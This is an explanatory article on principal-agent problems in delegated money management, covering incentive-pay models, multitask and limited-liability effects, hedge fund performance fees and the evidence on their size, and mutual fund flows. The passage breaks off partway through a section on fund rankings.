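# Principal-agent misalignment in delegated management: how managers' incentives diverge from the interests of those they act for

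## What delegation is and why interests diverge

The principal-agent problem is the conflict of interest that can arise when one person or body, the principal, has another, the agent, carry out a task on the principal's behalf. An investor who puts money into a fund is a principal, and the fund manager is her agent. Shareholders and chief executives have the same relationship, as do patients and doctors. Economists began to study the problem formally around 1970, but Adam Smith had raised it in 1776. He wrote that company directors, as "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would not watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the most cited paper in the field, opens with his remark. The problem is widespread in finance because so much of the industry manages other people's money. Some researchers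 now describe AI systems as agents in the same sense.

Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform some service and delegates some authority to decide. The authority is the key element, since a portfolio manager who chooses a client's shares has far more room to go wrong than a broker who buys the hundred shares the client has named. Three years earlier, Stephen Ross had described agency more broadly, including the state and the governed among his examples.

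Delegation creates a problem that a simple contract won't solve only when the principal and agent have different interests and the principal also lacks information. If a fund manager wants exactly what the investor wants, the investor loses nothing by not knowing about the trades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that an agent who shares the principal's objective needs no bonus. If the manager's and investor's interests differ but the investor sees everything the manager sees and does, the investor can write the conduct she wants into the contract and pay a flat fee only for that conduct. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, adds that chance must play a part too. If results depended on the agent's conduct alone, the principal could infer the conduct from the result. A fund's return depends on the market as well as the manager's work, so one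 bad year is weak evidence that the manager did poor work.

Adverse selection arises when the principal cannot see the agent's ability or type before hiring him, and moral hazard arises when she cannot see what he does once hired. Both terms come from insurance, where people who know they are likely to die young buy more life cover at any given premium, and people with fire insurance take less care with matches. An investor choosing a fund manager faces adverse selection because a skilled manager and a lucky one may have the same record. After she has chosen, she faces moral hazard because she cannot tell whether he is researching companies or copying other funds' holdings.

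Arrow prefers the names "hidden action" and "hidden information", and his hidden information also covers a case that is important in finance. An investor may see an action, such as the sale of a bond, but not know whether it was right because the manager acted on something only he had observed. The remedies also differ. An insurer can counter adverse selection by offering a cheaper policy with a higher deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays), which low-risk customers will choose. The usual tools against moral hazard are monitoring and pay.

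All such remedies cost something. Jensen and Meckling call the total the agency cost and divide it into three parts:

- monitoring costs, which the principal incurs in watching and restraining the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules;
- bonding costs, which the agent incurs to guarantee good conduct, for instance by paying for an outside audit or accepting limits on what he may decide;
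- the residual loss, which is the money value of the gap that remains between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

Jensen and Meckling argue that a positive agency cost does not prove waste. Iron ore is also costly compared with a world in which it is free, but that does not make using it inefficient. An owner who cannot afford to expand alone will accept some agency cost to bring in outside investors. He bears that cost himself, because investors who foresee his perks will pay less for the shares. Competition does not eliminate the cost either, because rivals that lose as much to delegation cannot drive the firm out of business. The argument depends heavily, though, on investors foreseeing how the manager will behave, since they bear the cost themselves when they don't.

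### The standard model of pay

How much of an agent's pay should depend on results? Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the standard answer. The agent chooses a level of effort, e, which the principal cannot observe. She can observe output:

x = e + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance σ², so a large σ² means that output is a poor guide to effort. She pays the agent

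w = a + bx

where a is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate, the agent's share of each extra unit of output. Effort costs the agent ce²/2. Each further unit of effort therefore costs him more than the last, and a larger c makes the cost climb faster. He also dislikes risk, to a degree r: an uncertain income is worth its average to him, less r/2 times its variance. The principal does not mind risk.

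The agent's choice is easy to work out. One more unit of effort brings him b in pay and costs him ce, so he stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. The principal can predict this even though she never sees e. The salary a only moves money from one to the other, so the best bonus rate is the one that makes their joint gain as large as possible. That gain is output, less the cost of effort, less the cost of the risk the agent bears:

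b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 0.5, then rcσ² = 1 and the best bonus rate is b = 0.5. The agent keeps half of each extra unit of output and supplies effort of 0.5. Output averages 0.5, and effort and risk cost 0.125 each, which leaves a joint gain of 0.25. With no bonus, the agent does nothing and the gain is zero. With b = 1, he works twice as hard, but effort and risk now cost 0.5 each and use up all the output, so the gain is again zero. If the principal could see effort, she would ask for e = 1 at a flat wage and the gain would be 0.5, twice what the best bonus rate achieves.

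The best bonus rate falls quickly as noise increases, dropping to 0.1 when σ² rises from 0.5 to 4.5. An agent who does not mind risk (r = 0) should keep all of any extra output he produces. In Arrow's example, a landlord charges a tenant farmer a fixed rent, so the farmer keeps the whole of each extra bushel and the landlord has no need to watch him.

James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, with normally distributed noise, the principal can do better than linear pay by paying a flat wage unless output falls below some very low threshold, and punishing the agent severely if it does. A disastrous result is then overwhelming evidence of slacking, so an agent who works hard is hardly ever punished, and the principal can get as close as she likes to the outcome she would have had with full information. Holmström regards the example as extremely unrealistic. It needs punishments that grow without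 limit, which no employer can inflict. It also assumes that the agent chooses his effort only once. A salesperson who can watch the month's total will game any threshold by holding back her next sale until next month once the target is safe or out of reach. Under linear pay, the next sale is worth the same to her whatever came before. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear scheme is the best one available when the agent can adjust effort continuously, given some particular assumptions about attitudes to risk.

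Pay need not depend on output alone. Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell each published in 1979, another measure is worth adding if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what output reveals. In fund management the obvious candidate is the return on the market index. Although the manager has no influence over it, it shows how much of the fund's return came from the market, so paying him on the difference between the two returns removes that part of the noise. With a smaller σ², the bonus rate can go up. Measures that arrive late belong in pay for the same reason, so Holmström favours making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares and options.

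The principle also justifies leaving some measures out of a contract. If a householder can prevent a burglary but cannot affect how much the burglars take, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the householder's precautions. Holmström warns against applying the principle mechanically to people who make several decisions. Removing the effect of the oil price entirely from an oil executive's pay would remove some luck, but it would also give the executive less reason to consider the oil price when deciding what to invest in.

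### When part of the job goes unmeasured

Arrow noted in a 1984 survey that principal-agent theory tended to imply very complicated pay schedules, while actual ones were simple. Sharecropping terms hardly varied from farm to farm, doctors' fees did not depend on whether the patient recovered, and executives' bonuses always had a large discretionary component. He attributed this partly to the cost of writing and checking elaborate contracts, and partly to influences outside the models, such as professional ethics and the judgement of superiors who know things that nobody could have specified in advance.

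Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus affects how the agent divides his attention among them as well as how hard he works. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part, which is known as the multitask problem. One of their examples is home-improvement contracts, which seldom include a bonus for punctuality even though homeowners care a lot about delays. A homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, so a bonus for punctuality could lead the builder to neglect both.

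An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the builder is willing to work eight hours a day without a bonus, and the value of his day's work is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a flat wage he doesn't mind how he divides the day, so he does as the homeowner asks and spends four hours on each. The work is worth 16. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder spends every hour on speed, because an hour of care earns him nothing extra. The bonus may even lead him to work ten hours, but the work is worth zero because he spends none of them on care.

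Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general version, which holds even for a builder who does not mind risk. The reason for the flat wage is therefore separate from the trade-off between effort and risk behind b = 1/(1 + rcσ²). The result rests on strong assumptions: the unmeasured task must be essential, an hour on one task must be a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, and the agent must be willing to do some work unprompted. If the tasks compete less directly, the best bonus is reduced but not zero, and it should be larger than otherwise if doing one task makes the other easier.

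The evidence they cite fits reasonably well. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, effectively a commission of 90 per cent or more, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the business and loses if its long-run value declines, whereas a salaried manager with a strong sales bonus would have every reason to neglect that value. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring what each person sold was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent representatives on commission.

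Firms that pay flat wages still try to influence conduct through rules, such as set hours and bans on outside work. Holmström interprets much of the bureaucracy that employees dislike as serving this purpose. A rule that prohibits alternative activities makes the principal's task relatively more attractive without tying pay to any part of it.

A bonus can also reward the wrong thing even when it is based on a perfectly precise measure. Suppose the agent can raise the measured result by real work or by manipulation, and a unit of either raises it by the same amount. With a quadratic cost for each activity (c = 1), a bonus rate of b produces b units of real work and b units of manipulation. The principal pays for both but benefits only from the real work. The joint gain is b − b², which is largest at b = 0.5 and falls to zero at b = 1. Measuring the same result more accurately would not help,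 because the measure already has no noise.

### Sharing gains but not losses

So far, we have assumed that the agent bears the losses under his pay formula as well as the gains. In practice, a principal can usually make an agent pay back only a limited amount, and others bear any losses beyond that. This limited liability changes which risks are worth taking for the agent.

Consider a manager who gets 10 per cent of profits and bears no losses. A safe investment earns 10, of which he gets 1 and the owner 9. A gamble either earns 30 or loses 30, with equal chance. If it wins, he gets 3 and the owner 27. If it fails, he gets nothing and the owner loses 30. The comparison looks like this:

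| Choice | Manager expects | Owner expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe investment | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Gamble | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The manager does better by gambling, although the gamble earns nothing on average and makes the owner give up a guaranteed 9. A larger share of profits would not change his decision. At 20 per cent, he would get 2 from the safe option and an average of 3 from the gamble. If he instead received 10 per cent of profits and bore 10 per cent of losses, the gamble would be worth nothing to him on average, and he would take the safe option, which pays him 1.

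Economists call such pay convex, meaning that it rises more with gains than it falls with losses. A hedge fund's performance fee is convex, so it resembles an option. The shareholders of a heavily indebted bank are in a similar position towards its lenders.

A cautious manager might still prefer a certain 1 to an even chance of 3 or nothing, but his caution does little to protect the owner. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, he will turn down the gamble that gains or loses 30 but accept one that gains or loses 50, on which the owner loses 2.5 on average.

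Making the manager share fully in losses is often not feasible. Arrow observes that everyone is averse to risks that are large compared with their own wealth, and that the president of a large corporation can hardly bear swings in its income personally. Jensen and Meckling add that limited liability shifts risk rather than removing it. When shareholders are not liable for a company's debts, its creditors bear the loss in a bankruptcy, and they charge a higher interest rate in return. The higher rate protects them only if they have a fair idea of the risks the company will take. Similarly, the owner in the example could cut the manager's pay to make up for the gamble, but only if she knew that he preferred it.

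### Gaps in the contract and chains of principals

She could also forbid gambles, but only the ones she can describe beforehand. An incomplete contract does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. Hart (2017) argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that actual contracts are incomplete, as they are ambiguous and badly worded and leave out important matters. In his example, a power company builds its plant beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later the ash content turns out to matter, but the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal because nobody could list every impurity at the start.

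It then matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart calls this the residual control right and identifies it with ownership. Investors can use this right where pay formulas fail. Kaplan and Strömberg, whose study of start-up financing Hart cites, found contracts that give the venture capitalist control of the board or the votes if earnings or net worth fall below a set level.

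Most of the theory concerns one principal and one agent, but retirement savings usually involve a chain of them. A worker pays into a pension scheme, the scheme's trustees hire a fund firm, and the fund firm employs a portfolio manager who picks the shares. The trustees are both agents of the saver and principals of the fund firm. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, because a manager who cannot fully control his subordinates loses something to them too. The same reasoning applies to a chain of separate firms. The saver has no contract with the portfolio manager and probably does not know who that is.

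The economist John Kay, in *Rebuild system for savers, not market makers*, lists registrars, custodians, nominees, trustees, investment consultants, platforms and advisers among the parties between a saver and a company. He grants that some reflect efficient specialisation, but thinks most exist because people are checking on one another. If he is right, the chain is largely a monitoring cost, and each new monitor has business interests of its own. *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* (2012), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that his review of British share markets for the government named misaligned incentives throughout the investment chain and a decline of trust as the main causes of short-termism. Responses to an earlier official call for evidence were milder, pointing to "some agency problems" in the chain, according to the government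 notice *Kay Review sets out measures to transform UK equity markets*.

In such a chain, "the principal" may be several parties who want different things. Unlike a colleague about to retire, a thirty-year-old saver can wait out a decade of poor returns. Their trustees may worry most about a shortfall at the next valuation, and the fund firm about keeping the trustees as clients. Even the shareholders of a single company may disagree, and Hart studied early in his career what a firm should do in that case.

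Such disagreement makes the multitask problem harder. If two principals each reward the task they care about, each bonus draws the agent's effort away from the other principal's task. Economists have generally treated this conflict as a major obstacle to strong incentives. *Incentives in Common Agency* acknowledges this view but proposes a way round the obstacle. The principals use monitoring that depends on circumstances and coordinate their rewards so that the agent sees the tasks as complements. This works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as he grows richer.

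## Hedge fund performance fees

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated pool of money from institutions and wealthy individuals. Its manager can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade derivatives, and often does not tell investors what the fund holds. Under the traditional "two and twenty" contract, each year the manager takes a management fee of 2 per cent of the fund's assets, whatever the results, and a performance fee of 20 per cent of any profit. Most contracts include a high-water mark, the highest past value of an investor's stake. The investor owes another performance fee only when her stake rises above that mark. A minority of contracts also set a hurdle, a minimum return the fund must beat before the manager earns a performance fee.

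Suppose a $100 million fund stands at its high-water mark. If it ends the year at $120 million, the manager earns a performance fee of $4 million, leaving the management fee aside. If it ends at $100 million or at $60 million, he earns no performance fee. With V for the fund's value at the end of the year and H for the mark,

performance fee = 0.2 × max(V − H, 0)

A manager who receives 20% of a fund's profits in effect holds a call option on a fifth of the fund. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. Its holder gains whatever the asset is worth above that price and loses nothing more if the asset falls far below it. Options are worth more when the asset's value swings more widely, and so is the fee. Unlike an ordinary option holder, the manager can choose how large those swings are. If the fund has an even chance of gaining or losing $10 million, his expected fee is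 $1 million. If the swing is $30 million, his expected fee is $3 million, although investors make nothing on average before fees in either case.

In *High-Water Marks and Hedge Fund Management Contracts* (2003), Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross priced the manager's contract as a series of options. Each time the fund reaches a new high, the manager collects his fee and the high-water mark moves up. After a loss the mark stays where it was, so his next option is worth less. They concluded that the mark reduces the value of the performance fee, but that the fees are still worth a significant part of the investor's wealth.

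### Why a straight share of profits is not enough

Neal Stoughton showed in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem* (1993) that raising a portfolio manager's bonus rate does not produce more effort, even if fees are changed so that he shares losses at the same rate as gains. A higher rate does produce more effort in the standard model of pay, but a portfolio manager controls the size of the bet as well as the work behind it.

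Suppose the manager's research tells him that an investment will return m per dollar on average, over and above the safe rate, with variance s². He puts q dollars of the fund into it and receives a share b of the gain or loss. If his dislike of risk is r, as before, the bet is worth this much to him:

bqm − rb²q²s²/2

The manager's share b and position q affect him only through their product bq, his own exposure, which he prefers to set at m/(rs²). If that is $1 million, he takes a $10 million position when his share is 10 per cent and a $5 million position when it is 20 per cent. Either way, his prospects are worth m²/(2rs²) to him, which does not depend on b. Good research is therefore worth the same to him at any share, so he does the same amount of it. An investor who doubles his share from 10 to 20 per cent gets no extra effort, and her own exposure to his ideas falls from $9 million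 to $4 million.

Stracca's *Delegated portfolio management*, a survey for the European Central Bank, treats fund management as a peculiar case within principal-agent theory and compares linear with nonlinear contracts. Stoughton found that a quadratic pay formula could get more effort than a linear one. His irrelevance result also requires a manager who can rescale his positions freely and whose willingness to take a given dollar risk does not depend on his wealth. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter point out in *Portfolio Performance and Agency* that the first assumption was standard in the literature. If the fund limits borrowing, the manager can no longer fully offset a lower share by taking a larger position, so the size of the share again has some effect on his effort.

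### What a manager without skill can earn

Stoughton's manager can learn something by working, but *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) examines how much a manager could earn with no ability to beat the market. It shows how such a manager can copy the results of any skilled manager, without knowing how she gets them, by selling insurance against rare events.

Suppose the mimic runs a $100 million fund and wants to show a return 10 per cent above a safe asset that pays 5 per cent. At the start of the year he sells options that pay out a fixed sum if the stock market falls below a certain level by a date soon afterwards. He chooses the level so that each dollar of promised payout sells for about 9.1 cents. He promises $110 million and collects $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, just enough to pay the claims. If the market falls that far, the buyers take everything. If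 it doesn't, he keeps the $10 million, holds the safe asset for the rest of the year and reports a fund worth $115.5 million.

Because the options sell at a fair price, the fund has at least a 1/1.1 chance, or about 90.9 per cent, of surviving the year. On average, it does no better than the safe asset. A manager who fakes an extra 10 per cent a year has a 1.1⁻¹⁰ chance, or about 38.6 per cent, of keeping it up for ten years. If he fakes only 4 per cent a year, the chance rises to 68 per cent.

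Foster and Young's general theorem shows that a mimic can produce any sequence of excess returns with a probability of at least one divided by their compound value. It also shows that his expected fees, as a share of his expected returns, are at least as high as those of the skilled manager he copies. Foster and Young add that the mimic need not be dishonest. A manager who sincerely believes he has outsmarted the market, but has only been lucky, has the same effect on his investors.

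The fees in the example total 4.4 cents a year for each dollar in the fund at the start of the year. The management fee is 2 per cent of the year-end value of $1.155, or 2.3 cents. The performance fee, charged here only on the return above the safe rate, is 20 per cent of 10.5 cents, or 2.1 cents. The working paper mistakenly gives the total as 4.4 per cent of the fund's year-end value, when it is 3.8 per cent. With the correction, a skilled manager who really earns the excess return collects about $74 million over ten years, instead of the paper's figure of more than $80 million, while the mimic can expect about $42 million.

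### Four remedies and their weakness

High-water marks do not stop the mimic from collecting performance fees. His fund reaches a new high every year until it is wiped out, so he earns a fee each year until then. After the collapse, no fund remains in which to recover the loss.

Investors could instead hold back the 20 per cent until the tenth year. If the fund is still there, the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young give that as its expected value, but their formula leaves out the chance that the fund has crashed. With a 0.386 chance of survival, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, on top of the management fees collected along the way. A manager who drew a bonus every year could expect about $20 million. Waiting therefore makes the bonus worth less to him, especially if he is impatient, but a manager with no skill can still expect a large sum because the fake gains compound just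 fast enough to offset the shrinking odds of survival.

Requiring the manager to keep his own money in the fund does not make the scheme reduce the expected value of his stake. Suppose $10 million of the $100 million is his. Leaving aside fees and the safe return, he has a 38.6 per cent chance of turning it into $25.9 million and otherwise loses it all, so on average he ends with $10 million. He may also be able to cancel the exposure with derivatives held outside the fund.

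A penalty is enforceable only if the manager deposits money beforehand, say $20 million, which he forfeits if the fund crashes. An unskilled manager mimicking a skilled one has a 61.4 per cent chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $12.3 million, so he will take the job only if the fee for surviving is above $31.9 million. But a skilled manager could have invested that $20 million herself and earned an extra $31.9 million on it, so she too will take the job only if the fee is higher than that. Any penalty that keeps out the mimic therefore also keeps her out. This result depends on her being able to earn the same return on her own money as she would for clients.

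All four arguments depend on the mimic caring only about his average payoff. A person with most of his savings in the fund is unlikely to accept a 61 per cent chance of losing them, and Foster and Young grant that managers who are cautious or building a long reputation may not try this. They reply that a mimic can spread the risk by starting several funds under separate management, each making an independent bet. But he would then have to raise money for each fund, and put his own money into each if investors insisted, so their reply is more convincing for postponed bonuses than for a large personal stake.

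The problem changes if investors can see more than the returns. An audited statement of gains and losses looks the same whether the profit came from research or from selling crash insurance, but a list of positions does not. Foster and Young accept that an auditor who found the simple version of their scheme might not be fooled, though a manager could disguise it. They conclude that skilled managers need to be more open about their strategies and risks, because investors cannot identify them from a track record. Otherwise hedge funds may end up like George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price and drive the good ones away. This kind of monitoring has drawbacks, though, because rivals can copy a good strategy once they know it, and investors gain nothing from seeing complicated positions they don't understand.

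### Why a manager might not gamble

Several theorists doubt that option-like pay makes managers reckless. Jennifer Carpenter's *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he runs and cannot hedge it. Giving him more options makes him more cautious, though he still takes enormous risks when the assets are far below the strike price, since he has little left to lose. When they are well above it, he shares in losses as well as gains and may choose a less volatile portfolio than he would for his own money.

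In 2004, Stephen Ross proved the broader result that no pay schedule makes every possible manager more willing to take risks. A convex schedule encourages a manager to take risks by softening his losses, but it also changes his wealth and magnifies swings in his income, and either effect can make him more cautious. Whether he becomes more willing to take risks overall depends on his own preferences.

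Stavros Panageas and Mark Westerfield showed in *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?* (2009) that even a manager who is indifferent to risk, and so lacks this kind of caution, will limit his bets if he expects to stay indefinitely. A failed gamble leaves the fund below its high-water mark and makes all his later performance fees harder to earn. They attribute the appetite for risk to the combination of convex pay and a fixed end date.

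In a hypothetical example, a manager runs a $100 million fund with a 20 per cent performance fee and no management fee. He can earn a safe 5 per cent every year, or he can spend the first year on a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $20 million and play safe after that. Over one year, the gamble brings him an average of $2 million in fees, compared with $1 million from the safe course. Over six years, the gamble brings an average of only $5.4 million, compared with $6.6 million, because after a loss he earns no fee for more than four years, until the fund passes its high-water mark of $100 million. The gamble pays him more on average only if he leaves within three years.

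The manager might also be able to close the fund after a bad first year and open another with a new high-water mark. If he can raise $60 million for the new fund, the gamble is worth $6.8 million over six years and he prefers it again. Panageas and Westerfield's reassuring result therefore depends on how much a manager loses by closing a fund.

In *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (2013), Lan, Wang and Yang model a manager who is indifferent to risk but behaves as if he were averse to it, and borrows less after losses, because he fears that investors will shut the fund. Closure would end his management fees, which make up most of his pay. In *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (2016), Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach estimate that, for the average fund, the incentive from attracting new money and earning later fees on it is at least 1.4 times as strong as the direct incentive from performance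 fees and the manager's own stake. A skilled manager has good reason to protect that future income. It is a weaker safeguard against an unskilled manager who mimics her, because he attracts the same new money for as long as his record matches hers.

### How 20 per cent became 50

Whether high-water marks keep managers in place is partly an empirical question. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021; published in a journal in 2026) followed 5,917 funds from 1995 to 2016, of which 4,700 had stopped reporting by the end. Funds publish returns after fees, so they reconstructed the fees from each fund's terms, tracking a separate high-water mark for each inflow of investors' money.

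The contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0 per cent, weighted by assets. Investors paid $113.3 billion in performance fees on total profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6 per cent. These profits are measured after subtracting management fees and a return equal to the interest rate on cash, so the fees would be a smaller share of all the money the funds made.

An investor in several hedge funds can pay more than the stated fee rate on her combined profit, partly because she cannot set one fund's loss against another's gain. If two funds each charge 20% of profits, and one makes her $100,000 while the other loses her $60,000, she pays a $20,000 fee on a combined profit of $40,000, or 50%. In option terms, she has sold a separate option on each fund, and together these are worth more than a single option on the whole portfolio. A management firm therefore has a reason to run two strategies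 as two funds rather than one.

The rest comes from profits on which investors paid fees and which the same fund later lost. The high-water mark should compensate them, since they owe nothing more until the fund has recovered. They have to be there for the recovery, however. The breakdown by Ben-David and colleagues adds each effect in turn:

| Step | Profits ($bn) | Performance fees ($bn) | Fees as share of profits |
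|---|---|---|---|
| Profits that the fund did not later lose | 410.9 | 78.6 | 19.1% |
| Subtract losses never recovered | 228.2 | 78.6 | 34.5% |
| Add fees on lost profits where investors withdrew | 228.2 | 97.9 | 42.9% |
| Add fees on lost profits where the fund closed | 228.2 | 110.1 | 48.3% |
| Add fees on lost profits in funds still running | 228.2 | 113.3 | 49.6% |

Funds below their high-water mark were three to four times as likely to close as those above it. Investors chased returns, as mutual fund investors also do, and withdrew money after losses, just when the right to recover those losses without paying performance fees was most valuable. Closures and withdrawals eliminated $49.9 billion worth of these rights, although many of the closed funds would probably never have recovered. By the end of 2008, the funds in the sample had lost a cumulative $1.3 billion since the start of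 the sample period, while their managers had collected almost $52 billion in performance fees.

The extra money did not go mainly to the best managers. Funds with lifetime profits of about 4 per cent a year took roughly half of those profits in performance fees, while funds with profits above 8 per cent took a quarter. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still charged performance fees averaging about 0.8 per cent of assets a year. Both mimics and managers who took ordinary risks without any particular skill would produce this pattern, so the fee data cannot distinguish between them.

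Private equity funds, which buy whole companies and sell them years later, usually promise their managers the same 20 per cent. In a sample of about 3,000 American funds, the effective rate was about 22 per cent. Investors commit money for years and can't easily withdraw it after poor returns, and managers typically earn their share as they sell the companies. Both features reduce the fees paid on gains that later disappear.

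After performance and management fees, hedge fund investors kept 36 cents of each dollar earned above the return on cash, according to Ben-David and colleagues. The researchers doubt that investors foresaw this, because industry estimates of total fees applied the contractual rate to average returns and so missed the effect of funds that lost money. This evidence is indirect, since nobody surveyed investors' expectations in the 1990s. If the researchers are right, investors bore this agency cost themselves.

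### Disputes over the size of the fees

In January 2025 LCH Investments, a firm that invests in hedge funds for clients, reached a similar figure by a different method, comparing all fees, including management fees, with all gains before fees. Hedge funds had made $3.7 trillion since 1969 and kept almost $1.8 trillion of it (McCabe, 2025, *Hedge-Fund Fees Eat Up Half of Clients' Profits*). Fees took about 30 per cent of gains until the early 2000s and more than 50 per cent in the following two decades. Rick Sopher, the firm's chairman, gave Mackenzie of Reuters the same explanation as the academic study: managers do not refund fees after a loss, and investors often leave before the recovery.

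Management fees are another cause of the increase since the early years. They took less than 10 per cent of gains in the late 1960s and 1970s and almost 30 per cent in the past two decades, according to StockNews24's *Hedge fund managers pocket nearly half of investment gains as fees* (2025). Because these fees are charged on assets, they take a larger share of gains when returns fall. The 20 most successful firms kept 34.3 per cent of their gains in fees and the rest kept 55.7 per cent, even though many of the top firms charge more.

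PivotalPath, a research firm in New York, disputes the overall figure. Wainewright (2025), in *How expensive are hedge fund fees, really?*, reports the firm's argument that commercial databases omit many strong funds and so understate the industry's performance. Using its own index, PivotalPath puts the managers' share at 34 per cent since 1998. The objection also applies to the academic study, which used two commercial databases. It has some merit, since a successful fund that is closed to new money has little reason to advertise its returns. But PivotalPath's index, which covers funds good enough for large institutions, may overstate the industry's performance.

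In *Did Hedge Funds Steal Half Their Investors' Money?*, Aaron Brown (2025) argues that fees should be judged by whether investors did better after paying them than they would have done in the market, rather than by the share of profits taken in fees. An index fund charges almost nothing and never beats its index, while a manager with a rare and certain talent could keep nearly all the extra profit and still be worth hiring. This is the right test of whether to invest, but it is an incomplete test of the contract, because a fee on profits that are later lost does not reward talent. Brown roughly estimates that performance fees took about 30 per cent of excess profits at the top 20 firms and 75 per cent elsewhere.

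### Changes to the contract

The largest firms have been moving away from two and twenty, though not always in the investor's favour. Multi-manager funds, which divide their money among many trading teams, often replace the management fee with "pass-through" charges that bill investors for the firm's costs, including traders' pay. In a sample of such firms, these charges ranged from 0.87 to 12.99 per cent, with a median of 4.53 per cent, according to Cambridge Associates' *2024 Hedge Fund Discretionary Expense Summary* (2025). If one team makes $50 million and another loses the same amount, the fund has earned nothing, yet investors still pay the first team's bonus, just as an investor in two separate funds would owe a performance fee to the one that gained.

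Wainewright reports that Balyasny Asset Management's flagship fund earned as much as 15.2 per cent in 2023 before compensation and other costs, but its investors received 2.8 per cent. The industry's trade group says that such arrangements are not typical and that management fees elsewhere have fallen. Some of the most expensive firms have delivered the best returns after fees.

Many investors want a hurdle equal to the return on cash. *An Open Letter to the Hedge Fund Industry* (2024) gives the example of a $1 billion fund that could have earned about 5.25 per cent in 2023 by holding cash. A 20 per cent fee on that return would have paid its manager $10.5 million for taking no risk. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Advantages and Challenges of Cash Hurdles for Fund Manager Incentive Fees* (2025) reports that 29 investors and three consulting firms initially signed the letter. A later copy lists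 43 investors and six consultants.

With a cash hurdle, investors would no longer pay performance fees for returns they can get at almost no cost. It would not stop unskilled managers from mimicking skilled ones, because the fee in Foster and Young's example already applies only to returns above the safe rate. It also raises the strike price of the manager's option, so a manager just short of the hurdle late in the year has a reason to gamble.

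Only about a quarter of hedge funds had any hurdle in 2024, according to Stevens's *Investors are paying for hedge funds' reluctance to use hurdle rates*. A large investor can negotiate better terms. The Texas teachers' pension fund dropped or replaced several managers, and the share of its market-neutral funds with a cash hurdle rose from 25 to nearly 40 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Texas Teachers gains allies in push for hedge fund fee reform*. *Texas Teachers' growing pressure on hedge fund fees is working* (2024) reports that about two thirds of the pension fund's hedge fund money is on "1-or-30" terms. Under these terms, the manager in effect receives the larger of 1 per cent of assets and 30 per cent of the profit above a benchmark.

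Investors' bargaining position has since weakened. Hedge funds earned their clients a record $543 billion after fees in 2025, according to LCH figures in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*. The industry took in $116 billion in net new money that year, the most since 2007, and more firms began turning investors away, as Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Say No to New Cash Just as Clients Rush to Allocate* describes.

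Most small investors in the United States have never paid a share of their gains to an adviser. The law generally forbids registered advisers to charge this way, because an adviser who shares gains but not losses may take too much risk (Gesmer Updegrove, *The SEC Wants To Let More Investment Advisers Charge Performance Fees*, 2026). The main exception covers wealthy clients, such as those with a net worth above $2.7 million. Mutual funds may tie fees to performance only if the fee falls for lagging an index as much as it rises for beating it.

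On 30 September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to relax these limits. Its *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) would let advisers charge performance fees to mutual funds and other regulated funds, and to more individual clients. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026) notes that ordinary savers who hold those funds could then pay these fees too, and gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. According to Dechert's *SEC Proposes To Significantly Expand Performance Fee Eligibility* (2026), the fee could not exceed 20 per cent of net gains, and the fund's board would have to approve it. But the fee could apply to gains on investments that the fund has not yet sold, so savers might pay for profits that later disappear.

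## Mutual fund rankings and managers' bonuses

Most American mutual funds charge no performance fee. Investors pay the firm that runs the fund, called its adviser, a percentage of the assets under management. Deli found in 2002 that 93 per cent of funds had contracts based only on assets, according to Ma, Tang and Wang's 2024 research survey, *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*.

The adviser's fee is linear by contract. A 10 per cent gain on the fund's investments raises the fee by 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent loss lowers it by 10 per cent. The contract contains nothing like the option in a hedge fund's performance fee. But the adviser's income also depends on fund flows, the money that clients put in or take out, and clients react far more strongly to success than to failure.

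### How clients reward the top of the table

In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), Sirri and Tufano ranked 690 American share funds each year from 1971 to 1990 against others with the same objective. They then measured how much each fund grew the following year beyond what its own return would have produced. Within the top fifth, a climb of five percentiles, say from the 85th to the 90th, was associated with extra new money worth 8.4 per cent of the fund's assets. The same climb anywhere else in the ranking was associated with between 0 and 1.4 per cent. The net flow of money was almost the same for a fund that finished last as for one at the 20th percentile.

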